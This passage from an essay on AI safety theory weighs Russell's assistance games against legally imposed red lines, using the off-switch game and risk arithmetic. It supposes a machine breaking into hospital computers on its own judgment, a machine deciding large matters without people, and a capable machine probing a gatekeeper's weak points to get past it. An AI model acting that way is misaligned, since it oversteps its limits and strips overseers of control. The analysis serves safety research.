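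It solves the problem only if people can answer. In the off-switch example with p = 0.6, if Harriet knows whether the plan is good, the robot asks her. If she has no idea, her answer is no better than a coin toss, so the robot goes ahead. The robot is equally uncertain in both cases, but in the second its uncertainty gives it no reason to defer.

The same could happen if the machine stayed uncertain because people hadn't worked out what they want, or because their preferences have gaps.

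The October claim also affects the theorem Russell hoped for in 2019, which would compare a machine with the best that any equally powerful machine could do for people. Whether anyone can prove that theorem depends on what information the other machines are allowed to have.

| Situation in the hotel example | Value to Harriet |
|---|---|
| A machine that somehow knows exactly what she wants | 18 |
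| A machine that can ask her, if she never errs | 18 |
| A machine that can't reach her | 10 |

The uncertain machine does as well as the all-knowing one when Harriet can answer, but falls 8 short when she can't, although no machine with the same evidence could do better. If Russell's benchmark includes all-knowing machines, his October claim implies that nobody will prove the theorem in general. If it includes only machines with the same evidence, the theorem might still be true, but it would guarantee less than many readers of the book probably assumed.

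Russell doesn't think every shortfall matters. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he replied to the worry that cultures hold different values. He wrote that moral dilemmas exist because there are good arguments on both sides, so machines could resolve most of them the wrong way without catastrophe. Whether the human race should survive isn't a dilemma of this kind. Red lines fit this view well, since they cover cases on which nearly everyone agrees and leave the rest for people to argue about.

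### What his collaborators think

Hadfield-Menell expected less from the theory than Russell did before the turn to red lines. If assistance games are mainly an analytical tool, as he said in 2021, there was less to retreat from. A tool for thinking about safe interaction doesn't compete with a rule about which systems companies may release. But his remarks are too old to show whether he thinks red lines are a good idea.

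Anca Dragan co-wrote both of the 2016 papers with Hadfield-Menell and Russell, and she also co-wrote the 2025 Minecraft paper. She and Russell were both still working on assistance games after he began calling for red lines.

Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who advised the work on observation interference alongside Russell, is more doubtful about a central part of the theory. In his slides *Conceptual Research on AI Safety*, he imagines a superintelligent machine that sincerely wants to know what people think of its decisions. He compares it to someone asking a dog whether the two of them should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or a walk in the park, but it can't say anything useful about the two countries, and even after the move it will hardly understand what has happened.

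In the off-switch game's terms, the dog's error rate is low for dinner and close to 50 per cent for emigration. A machine with an accurate model of people would likewise consult them about small matters and decide the large ones itself. People would then lose control even though the machine was not mistaken about what they want and was not trying to deceive them.

The comparison with a dog may be exaggerated. Advisers can explain a complicated choice to a person but not to a dog, and a machine that needed good answers would have a reason to find such explanations. Red lines also help, because people draw them in advance and in terms they understand. For example, people can object to a machine copying itself without following its reasoning.

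### Can one machine satisfy both proposals?

Red lines can complement assistance games only if the two work together in the same machine. Russell's own loophole principle seems to count against this, because a red line is a prohibition.

But a red line applies to the developer. A company can comply by giving its machine no incentive to cross the line, which is what assistance games are for. It can also limit what the machine can do, or not release it. Russell's old objection about the moat full of piranhas applies only if the company writes the prohibition into the goal of a standard-model machine.

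Companies can look for loopholes as well. In the 2024 talk, Russell complained of repeated attempts, while the European Union was drafting its AI Act, to define general-purpose AI systems as not being AI, which would have exempted them from the law. His principle is therefore a good reason to write red lines very carefully, but it doesn't show that red lines contradict the programme.

Red lines conflict more seriously with the first of his three principles, that a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. Such a machine has no absolute prohibitions. If it concluded that breaking into a hospital's computers would save patients, and that people on the whole would want this, it would break in. A red line against breaking into computers would forbid this even if people would be glad of it.

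Someone who mostly trusts the machine could still want the line. Suppose that, when the machine judges a break-in to be worthwhile, it is wrong with probability q. A good break-in is worth B and a bad one costs L. Forbidding them all is better on average when

q > B / (B + L).

If a bad break-in does a million times as much harm as a good one does good, the ban is worth having if the machine is wrong more than about once in a million times. The machine can't reliably do this calculation itself, because its own model leaves out the errors that matter most.

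This argument for red lines concedes to the critics that the machine's model of people could be wrong. If the model were certain to be right, there would be no reason to forbid the machine from doing what it thought best for them. But Russell had already acknowledged this weakness in 2019, with his example of a robot whose prior excluded the truth, and red lines are a practical response to it.

The two proposals could also together meet his one-in-100-million limit. Suppose that each year a machine has a one-in-10,000 chance of misreading people so badly that it tries something catastrophic, and its gatekeeper has a one-in-10,000 chance of failing. If the two failures are independent, the combined risk is one in 100 million.

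They probably wouldn't be independent, because a capable machine that wanted to get past the gatekeeper would search for its weak points. If it succeeded one time in ten, the risk would rise to one in 100,000. To get back to the limit with the same gatekeeper, the developer would need a machine that tries only once in ten million years. The developer would then face the problem that assistance games were meant to solve, which is how to build a machine that doesn't want to get past the gatekeeper.
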